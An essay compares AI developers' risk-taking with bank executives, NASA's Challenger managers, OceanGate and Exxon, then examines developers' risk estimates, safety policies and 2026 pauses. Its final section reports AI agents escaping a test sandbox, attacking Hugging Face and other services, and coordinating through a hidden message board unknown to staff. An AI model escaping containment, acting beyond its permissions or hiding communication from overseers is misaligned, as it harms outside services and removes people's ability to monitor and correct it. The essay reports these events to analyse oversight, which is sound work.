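A ruinous loss can be the result of a calculated gamble. Suppose a chief executive owns $100 million of shares that she can't sell without alarming investors. A risky strategy would bring her an extra $10 million a year in cash, with a 5% chance each year of a collapse that makes the shares worthless. Her expected loss is only $5 million a year, so she knowingly takes the risk. If the collapse comes in the ninth year, her $100 million loss will get much more attention than the $80 million she had already received.

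Bebchuk and colleagues concede that the executives did not foresee the collapse, since they could have sold far more shares in 2007 than they did, and that the paper does not show that pay changed any decision. So the two papers disagree less than they seem to. The collapse surprised the bank chiefs, and some of them would have had reason to gamble even if they had known the odds.

Neither paper measures harm to people outside the bank, the kind of externality that matters most for AI. *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* (2011) treats the two explanations as rivals and defines the incentive view as the claim that executives took excessive risks at the expense of long-term shareholders. This definition leaves out taxpayers and the people who lost their jobs in the recession. A chief executive who cares only about shareholders will ignore any loss beyond what the bank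 is worth, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz themselves cite research on how deposit insurance can make extra risk profitable for shareholders. The banks whose chief executives were best aligned with shareholders did worst, and this may therefore be a sign that the incentives of the whole bank were misaligned.

### Engineers and managers at NASA

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

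In this case, the estimates could be checked against earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. The 24 safe flights before Challenger gave their estimate little support, since a run like that is likely even at a risk of 1 in 100.

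Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure, which resemble the diagnoses of misaligned incentives and mistaken beliefs. Managers may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's perfection to keep its funding. Or they may have "sincerely believed it to be true" (quoted in Laboratorium, 2003), which he thought would show an almost incredible lack of communication with their own engineers.

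Feynman also ran a small test, which he describes in his 1988 memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* He asked three engineers and their manager to write down, without discussion, the chance that an engine failure would stop a flight from being completed. The engineers' answers came to about 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he couldn't quantify it and, when Feynman pressed him, settled on 1 in 100,000. He seems to have believed this figure, but he also had good reason to stand by the official number when talking to a presidential commissioner.

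The sociologist Diane Vaughan makes the fullest case for sincere belief in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She had expected to find that managers broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. The archives led her to conclude that they had mostly followed the rules, which had slowly come to permit something dangerous. In what she calls the normalisation of deviance, a group accepts a small departure from what the design allows, nothing terrible happens, and that departure becomes the standard for judging the next one.

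NASA departed from its own design standard by accepting damage to the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The design allowed no damage. Engineers found some after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, analysed it and decided that the seals had enough safety margin. They treated worse damage on later flights in a similar way. In a hypothetical case, a team that accepts 10% more damage each time will be accepting more than twice the original amount after eight increases, although no single increase looked reckless.

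The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against flying below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's own managers then overruled them. Vaughan points out that the engineers' evidence was patchy. For example, hot gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. She argues that the managers could honestly believe the case for delay was unproven by the standards the group had used for years.

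Vaughan's critics think this lets the managers off too lightly. The presidential commission had plainly pointed to incentives when it concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position "to accommodate a major customer". Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studies accidents, objected in 1999 that Vaughan explains by culture what was really an exercise of power, since the people who understood the danger spoke up and their superiors overrode them. Thiokol's engineers testified that they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe, and that reversal is hard to explain as following the rules.

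Vaughan's account seems stronger for the five years before the launch than for the last evening. It gained some support in 2003, when NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after managers had grown used to insulating foam breaking off the fuel tank. The Challenger disaster had badly harmed the agency, so it had a strong incentive to avoid another one. But we can't tell from the archives how far schedule pressure shaped the standards themselves. If engineers kept accepting whatever amount of damage allowed the next flight to leave on time, normalisation was partly a motivated belief.

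### The chief executive who rode along

In June 2023 the submersible Titan imploded on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard, including the pilot, Stockton Rush, who was chief executive of OceanGate, the company that built it. Passengers had paid up to $250,000 each. Rush could have sent another pilot and stayed on the ship, so the case directly tests the prediction about personal exposure, one of those that separate the two diagnoses in the simple model.

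The US Coast Guard's report of August 2025 found that the loss was preventable. It blamed inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection, and described how managers used the threat of dismissal to keep staff quiet about safety. OceanGate had fired its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, in 2018 after he raised concerns about the hull. According to a transcript of a meeting that year, made public during the Coast Guard's inquiry, Rush told colleagues that he had no desire to die and that diving in the vessel was one of the safest things he would ever do.

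Rush would hardly have gone down in the submersible repeatedly if he had known the hull was likely to fail and had simply left the harm to others. His engineering director, Tony Nissen, testified that he had refused to dive in the first version of the vessel. The two men had access to much the same information but made opposite choices about their own lives, which is good evidence that they disagreed about the risk.

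But Rush's willingness to ride along does not show that he thought the danger was negligible. Roughly one in a hundred people who try to climb Everest die there, and most who try know the odds. A man who enjoys adventure might accept a 1% risk for himself, but that doesn't entitle him to expose paying passengers to it while assuring them that the vessel is safe.

OceanGate also had poor incentives. Its passengers signed waivers that mentioned death repeatedly, and it avoided independent certification, which would have taken time and money. A later engineering director testified that by early 2023 the company was so short of cash that it asked employees to go without pay for a while. Rush's reputation depended on proving that a carbon-fibre hull could reach the Titanic, which most experts doubted. He therefore had financial and personal motives both to dive and to believe that diving was safe.

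The most telling episode came in July 2022, when people aboard the Titan heard a loud bang as it returned to the surface. Rush attributed the noise to the hull shifting in its frame. Sensors that he had promoted as the vessel's main safety feature then recorded a change in how the hull behaved under pressure. The Coast Guard concluded that OceanGate should have investigated, but the company kept diving and later left the Titan outdoors through a Canadian winter. Ignoring a readily available warning suggests motivated belief, as it does when people refuse medical tests. Rush also dived in the Titan himself, which someone who cared only about money would not have done. He died aboard it, so nobody can ask him how he interpreted the readings.

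### What Exxon's scientists expected

The oil company Exxon is the clearest case of the opposite kind, because most of its scientists' forecasts of global warming were accurate. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections*, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes (2023) compared all the known forecasts in documents by the company's scientists between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. The average forecast was warming of 0.20°C per decade, about the same as academic and government scientists were predicting. The company's scientists also correctly predicted that human-caused warming would first be detectable around the year 2000.

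In public, Exxon stressed doubt about climate science. Its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said in 1999 that climate projections relied on "completely unproven climate models" or on speculation. In 2000, the company ran a newspaper advertisement titled "Unsettled Science".

In the simple model's terms, Exxon's internal estimate was close to the best estimate, but its borne share was tiny because most of the damage from its products would fall on other people and later generations. Few other companies' private forecasts have been checked so thoroughly against events. Supran and colleagues could check Exxon's only because the climate changes slowly enough for scientists to compare forecasts with what happened.

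A scientist's forecast does not show what a chief executive believed. NASA's engineers also had good numbers, and their managers may sincerely have disregarded them. The link between forecast and belief is stronger at Exxon, because a senior scientist, James Black, had briefed its top management committee on global warming as early as 1977. But Raymond became chief executive 16 years later and may have persuaded himself that the models were poor. An executive could also have accepted the temperature forecasts and still thought that the benefits of cheap fuel outweighed the harm from oil.

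"Concealment" is also a slightly awkward word for what Exxon did, since its scientists published many of their results in academic journals. The company's public statements contrasted with those papers. ExxonMobil rejects the charge, and its spokesman responded to the study by citing a 2019 New York court ruling in its favor. That case concerned whether the company had misled investors about the costs of climate regulation, and the ruling did not clear it of responsibility for climate change.

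### How far these tests carry over to AI

The test with houses worked because the managers' homes were exposed to much the same danger as their products. AI employees own nothing that would reveal their beliefs about a catastrophe in the same way. Low retirement savings would be ambiguous, because a person has little reason to save if she expects the world to end or if she expects AI to make everybody rich. Sales of company shares are also ambiguous, because a sensible employee will want to spread her savings whatever she thinks of the risk, and a private company may let her sell only at certain times.

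Smaller dangers would be easier to study. A researcher could ask whether engineers who assure customers that an AI agent is safe let it read their own email and use their own bank accounts. Few people would take the assurances seriously if the engineers kept it away from both. Engineers who used it freely would show confidence about everyday faults, but not necessarily about catastrophe, just as a manager's new house did not show what she thought of the worst loans.

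An AI company could also repeat Feynman's exercise by asking engineers and managers, separately and anonymously, how likely a system is to cause a disaster. A thousandfold gap would suggest that information was not reaching senior management, even if nobody knew which group was right. Agreement would be only weak evidence that the estimates were right, because colleagues can share the same error and an AI company has nothing like NASA's record of thousands of rocket flights to check them against.

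The Titan test hardly applies to AI, because it depends on people being able to stay on the ship instead of diving. But the risk to his own life did not make Rush careful, which is evidence against the argument that a founder who would die with everyone else can safely decide for them whether to take the risk.

Internal documents look more promising, but they are harder to interpret than they were in Exxon's day. An oil company scientist in 1980 had little reason to think that outsiders would one day check his forecasts. AI researchers and their lawyers know what happened to Exxon, so the absence of an alarming memo is now weaker evidence of sincere confidence. For the same reason, an alarming memo would be stronger evidence of sincere concern, though outsiders could not check its forecast of a catastrophe as Supran and colleagues checked Exxon's forecasts. They could check a company's forecasts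 of less serious things, such as how soon its models would be able to find serious flaws in software.

All of these inquiries also followed failures, so engineers who ignored a warning and turned out to be right are mostly missing from the record. The cases can show how a confident person came to be mistaken, but not what proportion of confident people are mistaken.

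## What AI developers say about the risk

Several heads of AI companies have warned that their own products could bring down civilisation. Exxon's chief executive, by contrast, told the public that the science of global warming was unproven, while the company's own scientists forecast warming accurately. The AI warnings seem to count against the view that developers take excessive risks because they mistakenly believe the danger is small, since a person who puts the chance of catastrophe above one in ten hardly thinks it negligible. But the published figures are for different events over different periods, and people don't always act on the numbers they quote.

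### Who has said what

The best-known recent estimate comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In September 2026 he wrote on X that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this was his personal view, not an official Anthropic estimate.

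In a 2023 interview, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. That could include a disaster that most people survive. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes him alongside several other industry figures. It accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone.

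Sam Altman accepted in a September 2026 interview that AI could escape human control, according to Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (2026). He, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* in 2023. It calls for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

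The non-profit Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda said it was at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports secondhand that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave an even higher figure.

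| Who | When | Chance | Of what, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2023 | 10–25% | Civilisation-scale catastrophe, no date |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2026 | No number | AI escaping human control is possible |
| Elon Musk, xAI | June 2025 | No number | AI will "most likely" be good for humanity |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2023 | No number | Signed the statement on extinction risk |
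| Yann LeCun, formerly Meta | 2026 | No number | "Zero concerns" about human extinction |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2026 | About 50% | Extinction, no date |
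| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | 2026 | At least 10% | Extinction, no date |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | 70%, reportedly | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

Headlines tend to omit the conditions attached to these estimates. If Williams thought there was a 50% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that this would cut the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 40%. Irving's figure has no deadline, and the chance that something ever happens is at least as high as the chance that it happens within ten years.

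Some of the figures may also be closer than they look. In October 2026, Jacob Coxon said that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction (CNBC, carried by Ya Libnan, 2026). Someone who thought loss of control had a 55% chance of happening, and a one-in-five chance of killing everyone if it did, would put the risk of extinction at 11%, about the same as Hubinger's estimate.

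### Whether insiders are less worried than outsiders

If mistaken beliefs cause excessive risk-taking, developers' private estimates of the risk should be lower than those of informed outsiders. The survey that Scott Alexander cited is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which was conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports its main figures, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives those from the previous round. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. The Delphi study of 272 experts asked about less extreme disasters.

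| Survey | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Human extinction from AI this century | About 3% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18% |
| Delphi study, late 2025 | Harm such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses from dangerous AI capabilities within five years, with no new safeguards | Mean 21.5% |
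| Cybernews, October 2026 | An AI catastrophe this century | Over four in ten gave at least 10% |

Except for LeCun, developers have published figures no lower than these. Amodei's range starts at the researchers' median, and every number in the first table is above the 3% from the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament.

The researchers' answers are a weak benchmark. Only about a tenth of the 19,874 people AI Impacts invited replied. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined because he objected to the framing, as did the critics Lashkari quotes. Answers can also depend heavily on wording. The researchers expected an even chance by 2042 that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but they gave 2098 for the full automation of every occupation.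 The doubling of the median between the two rounds is also less dramatic than it sounds. In the later round, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median barely reached that figure, and the mean rose by only two points.

Portfolio also describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening.

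The developers' figures have a worse sampling problem. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and it says that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview and that safety teams are overrepresented. Self-selection can skew estimates considerably. At a public event on AI extinction risk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate before the discussion was about 50%, roughly three times the average in the 2023 survey of researchers. Hubinger and Nanda may likewise be unrepresentative of their colleagues.

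A fair comparison would ask random samples of company staff and academics the same question. AI Impacts surveyed people who had published in leading venues, and it thinks researchers at the most advanced companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The Delphi study collected answers anonymously and reported them only in aggregate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes closest to a fair comparison. It sorts 111 experts into safety researchers, academics and industry professionals, and finds that those who know least about AI safety are also the least concerned. This may be because knowledge makes people worry or because worried people read more about safety. Either way, the views of engineers who write about safety are weak evidence of what the rest of a company believes.

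Coxon sees a difference between his two former employers, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, he said that OpenAI's employees had not fully recognised the possible consequences of advanced AI, whereas people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. His description of OpenAI fits the belief diagnosis, while that of Anthropic is closer to the incentive diagnosis, though mistrust of rivals can itself be mistaken. This is one man's impression, and his account of OpenAI is in some tension with his public statement that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone.

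A developer can give a high estimate of the risk from AI while thinking the technology less dangerous than others do. Portfolio notes that the median member of one expert panel expects much less progress in AI than the heads of the leading companies do. Suppose a chief executive thinks superintelligence has a 90% chance of arriving within ten years and a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. His estimate of the risk for the decade is 13.5%. A professor who puts both chances at 30% gets 9%. The chief executive's estimate is higher, but he thinks superintelligence is half as likely to cause a catastrophe if it arrives, and that is the belief that matters when he decides whether to release it.

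### Low-risk models in a high-risk decade

When a company releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on how the model behaved in tests and what risks it might pose. The company may describe the model as low risk in the card even while the head of the company warns of a catastrophe. Hubinger made both kinds of statement within days of each other, putting the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and, as Outlook India reports, saying that existing models pose a low risk.

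These statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about everything the industry will build. In the earlier example, 20 releases each carried an independent 1% risk, and the chance of at least one catastrophe was about 18%.

The risk per model could be much smaller. If the industry released 200 advanced models over the decade, a risk of about 1 in 1,900 from each would produce a total risk of 10%.

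Hubinger is concerned about future systems that could improve themselves, so his view is closer to the earlier example in which risk doubles with each release. In that case, a low-risk rating in an early model's card would be correct, but somebody would still have to notice when later models were no longer low risk.

The models' risks may not be independent. If they all depended on one question, such as whether a training method secretly produces hostile goals, 20 models with a 1% risk each might have a combined risk of only 1%. The total could be anywhere from 1% to about 20%, and nobody can calculate it from system cards without knowing how much the risks overlap.

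A company could honestly describe every one of its models as low risk and still take an excessive risk with each. If each life is worth $10 million, as in the calculation based on Weil's bet, a one in 1,900 chance of extinction is an expected loss of about $42 trillion. No single model is likely to bring benefits that large.

### Warnings as advertising

Some critics question the motives behind the warnings. Talk of doom can impress investors and customers because it implies that the product is very powerful. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports the related worry that such talk distracts people from present harms and leads to rules that favour the largest companies. A rule that costs every developer $50 million a year, for example, would have little effect on a company with $50 billion in revenue but would close most start-ups. LeCun considers the capture and central control of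 AI to be the biggest danger.

Developers who give precise percentages add to the suspicion that their worry is insincere. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that journalists hear "10%" from somebody with Hubinger's job title and assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a track record of predicting extinction by AI. This is a good reason not to treat the number as a measurement, but it doesn't make the worry insincere.

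One reply is that some founders warned about AI before their companies existed or had models to sell. Altman wrote shortly before he co-founded OpenAI that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Musk called AI "far more dangerous than nukes" before he started xAI.

The reply is weaker than it looks, because founders need funding before they need customers. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that in 2015 a talented executive could win attention and tens of millions of dollars by telling funders, who perhaps believed it more sincerely, that AI was a world-ending issue. They also recall a remark, made before OpenAI existed, that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The remark sounds to them like someone trying to seem visionary. Yudkowsky and Soares have their own interest in the matter,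 since they are selling a book and their research institute depends on people taking the danger seriously.

Warnings that go against the speaker's own interests are better evidence. After Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Musk endorsed the call, investors began selling shares, according to Business Today (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so this was a bad time to frighten buyers. But a slowdown that applied to everyone could also protect whichever company was ahead, so the harm to each company is hard to separate from the benefit.

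Employees have less to gain from regulation than their companies do, though they usually own shares. When the Palisade interviewers brought up marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the danger. Outsiders with no shares in these companies give similar warnings. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Marketing can't explain warnings from people like him or from the academics who answered the AI Impacts survey, though it may still explain why a company chooses to repeat them.

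### Saying ten per cent and believing it

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt the executives' sincerity for almost the opposite reason. They think the danger is real and that many who warn about it don't believe their own words deeply enough. What a person says in public, what he tells himself and what he expects to happen can all differ. Engineers generally aim to keep a bridge's chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. Amodei's lowest figure for a civilisation-scale catastrophe is ten thousand times that limit, yet he presented it calmly and added that everything would probably go fine.

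Developers' calm when they discuss the risk is weak evidence that they don't believe in it, since surgeons also speak calmly about operations that kill one patient in ten. But a high public estimate doesn't rule out the belief diagnosis, because the number a developer quotes may differ from q, the estimate it acts on. If the developer in the first worked example really believed the chance of catastrophe was 10%, it would expect to pay $1 trillion under full liability and would stop. If it said 10% in interviews but still acted on 0.1%, it would go ahead as before.

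Developers who believe the risk estimates may carry on because of their rivals, so continued development does not show that the estimates are fake. Musk gave this explanation in June 2025, and it does not require him to think the danger is small. He said he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realised "it's happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He added that even if AI turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it.

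Amodei's range also covers the whole technology, and executives rarely say how much they think one of their own releases adds to the danger.

A few prominent people dispute how bad extinction would be rather than how likely it is. The Google co-founder Larry Page fell out with Musk over this, according to an account that Yudkowsky and Soares quote. Page expected humans to merge with machines and the best kinds of intelligence to win, and he called Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Someone with this view may estimate the odds accurately but assign a much smaller value to the harm, H, in the model than most of the public would, so better evidence about the risk would not change their mind.

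### The New York hearing

On 5 October 2026, the New York City Council questioned four AI companies under oath. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that looks for dangerous capabilities in its models. OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, Google sent Alice Friend and Meta sent Shane Cahill, all of whom work on policy. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, said every company except Meta agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Musk's SpaceXAI received a subpoena but did not attend.

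Menin concluded from the witnesses' answers that "no company here, can quantify the risk of something cataclysmic happening", and called the answers "troubling at best". She was also frustrated by the lack of direct answers about who would be legally liable if an AI model caused a death or serious financial harm.

The witnesses' silence contrasts sharply with Hubinger's post a month earlier, but he was speaking for himself and they were speaking for their companies. A company has good legal reasons to avoid giving a number. Anyone who later sued it could use a figure like 10% as evidence of recklessness, and its own researchers' public statements would contradict a figure like one in a million. The witnesses may also have agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that nobody can defend such a figure. A company could stay silent whether it privately fears the worst, has never taken the danger seriously,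 or doesn't know how large the risk is.

Even if the companies were being honest when they said "we don't know", that answer would be awkward for them, because a company that releases a model needs some reason to think the risk is below the break-even point. A company with such a reason could have told the council what upper limit on the risk it relied on and which tests supported it.

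## What AI developers' conduct shows

A company that won't quantify the risk still has to decide when to hold a model back. Anthropic and OpenAI made several such decisions in 2026 and explained most of them in public. AI companies have also taken positions on laws that would make them pay for disasters, and a lawsuit has revealed some of OpenAI's early private correspondence.

### Slowing down only if others do

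A developer that fears both the technology and its rivals should hold back when it has a comfortable lead or when everyone else is holding back. Otherwise it will carry on, like the developer who refused to create a 10% risk alone but accepted one extra percentage point. A developer that thinks its systems are safe has little reason to write these conditions for holding back into its rules.

Anthropic has written them into its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules by which it manages catastrophic risk. The first version, from September 2023, was simpler. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February and ties the promise to delay to what competitors do:

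| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
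| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row is an inference from what the policy leaves out, and it describes the situation that people worried about a race fear most. "Highly capable" is also a high bar, since the working test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

The policy justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Fortune (2026). Semafor reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulatory action.

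When Anthropic (2026) announced its new, looser policy, it wrote that its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from them was low. This is almost the opposite of what we might expect under the belief diagnosis, in which a company loosens its rules because it has come to think the danger is smaller. The tests could not show that the risk was high either, and Anthropic cited this ambiguity as one reason for the change, along with a political climate hostile to regulation and a RAND report that called the strongest level of security "currently not possible". A company might well drop a promise that it could neither measure nor keep, whatever its competitors were doing. Anthropic also dropped the promise before keeping it had become very burdensome.

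The argument depends on the beliefs that Anthropic's rivals would not stop and that the world would be less safe if Anthropic fell behind them. Both beliefs are convenient for Anthropic. The summer of 2026 provided weak evidence against the first, because when OpenAI halted some of its training, Anthropic halted some too. But each company was responding to its own accidents, and neither stopped for long enough to show what the other would do if it gained a real lead.

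Both companies have since asked for a collective slowdown. In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI development, and OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules, "not private companies acting alone" (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). After the Hugging Face break-in in July, some of Anthropic's leaders and many of its employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public letter calling for coordination.

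Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that the industry must slow down. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous ones would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. However, Anthropic took on only the first of his three steps, embedded evaluators, by itself. Limits on the speed of progress would have to wait for other companies and governments. He added that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

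A few days later, Altman told a conference in San Francisco, without naming any company, that he disliked hearing companies promise to be responsible only "if other companies are responsible" (Financial Express). This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's policy, but since 2025 OpenAI's own safety framework has also made some safeguards depend on what rivals do. OpenAI representatives have also said they talked to Anthropic and Google about pausing, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

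Calling for a joint slowdown costs a company little if the slowdown probably won't happen. For example, if a slowdown would cost the company $50 billion and its managers see a 4% chance that governments will ever arrange one, the expected cost of the call is $2 billion. The chance did not look high in September. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that Donald Trump refused and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but points out that Anthropic is winning it. A shared slowdown could protect Anthropic's lead.

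Others have looked for a step that a sincere company could take alone. Willison (2026) reproduces a proposal by Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who doesn't himself want a slowdown. The company with the best model would stop using it to develop more advanced AI, while everyone else could use it freely. Howard pointed out that Anthropic was doing the reverse. His test isn't conclusive, because rivals could use the best model to build a better one, and the frontier would still advance. Asked about Anthropic's June proposal in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. He may be right, but a developer trapped in a race it disliked would behave in much the same way.

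### After the break-in at Hugging Face

A frightening accident should make developers more careful if they had underestimated the danger. But the accidents of 2026 were public, so they also led to pressure from regulators, customers and lawyers, which could make a developer more careful even if it had already known the danger.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face and four other services. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), the agents had worked together for months, leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about. The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had got into real computer systems because an outside tester had left an internet connection open. A few days later, the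 UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during another test.

The companies then stopped quite a lot of work, much of it reinforcement learning (RL).

| Company | What it stopped | When it restarted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet | Case by case; many were still waiting on 18 August |
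| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | 28 August |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | By 31 August, with new safeguards |
| Anthropic | RL in its higher-risk training environments | Mostly after several weeks; some were still paused on 31 August |

The details come from the companies' own publications, which are OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and outsiders cannot easily check them. Smaller training runs and product work continued, so neither company stopped work entirely.

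OpenAI complained of "great cost and delays". Its new monitoring is a heavy, continuing expense because it uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Before July, OpenAI had closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Fortune that closely watching what agents do is "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI may have neglected this precaution because it underestimated the danger or because close monitoring didn't seem worth the money.

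An example with invented numbers shows why the new spending doesn't settle which explanation is right. Suppose monitoring costs $200 million a year and halves the chance of a $10 billion accident. A company that would bear the whole loss should pay for monitoring if it puts the yearly chance of an accident above 4%. A company that would bear only a fifth of the loss should pay only if it puts the chance above 20%. The break-in could have raised OpenAI's estimate of the chance by revealing what its agents could do. The attention it drew from Congress could also have raised the share of the loss that OpenAI expected to bear.

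The companies had good reason to fear the government. In June, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. After the incidents, lawmakers were demanding measures that included the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, on which the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu has published a report. Both companies were also considering selling shares to the public, although Altman had decided by mid-September that a sale would be "ill-advised".

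On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out a "Critical" capability in Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the break-in. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's own safety framework had committed it to pausing development at that point, and the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the Hugging Face break-in. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, it confirmed the rating and said Astra's safeguards were now good enough for release. In February, Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause, but it still stopped some of its training in the summer.

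There is fairly good evidence that both companies learned something. Anthropic admitted in September that its checks before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe, which was awkward for a company that sells itself on safety, and it added tests for the behaviour it had missed. Amodei wrote that the break-in and AI's growing ability to build its own successors had changed his mind about speed. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

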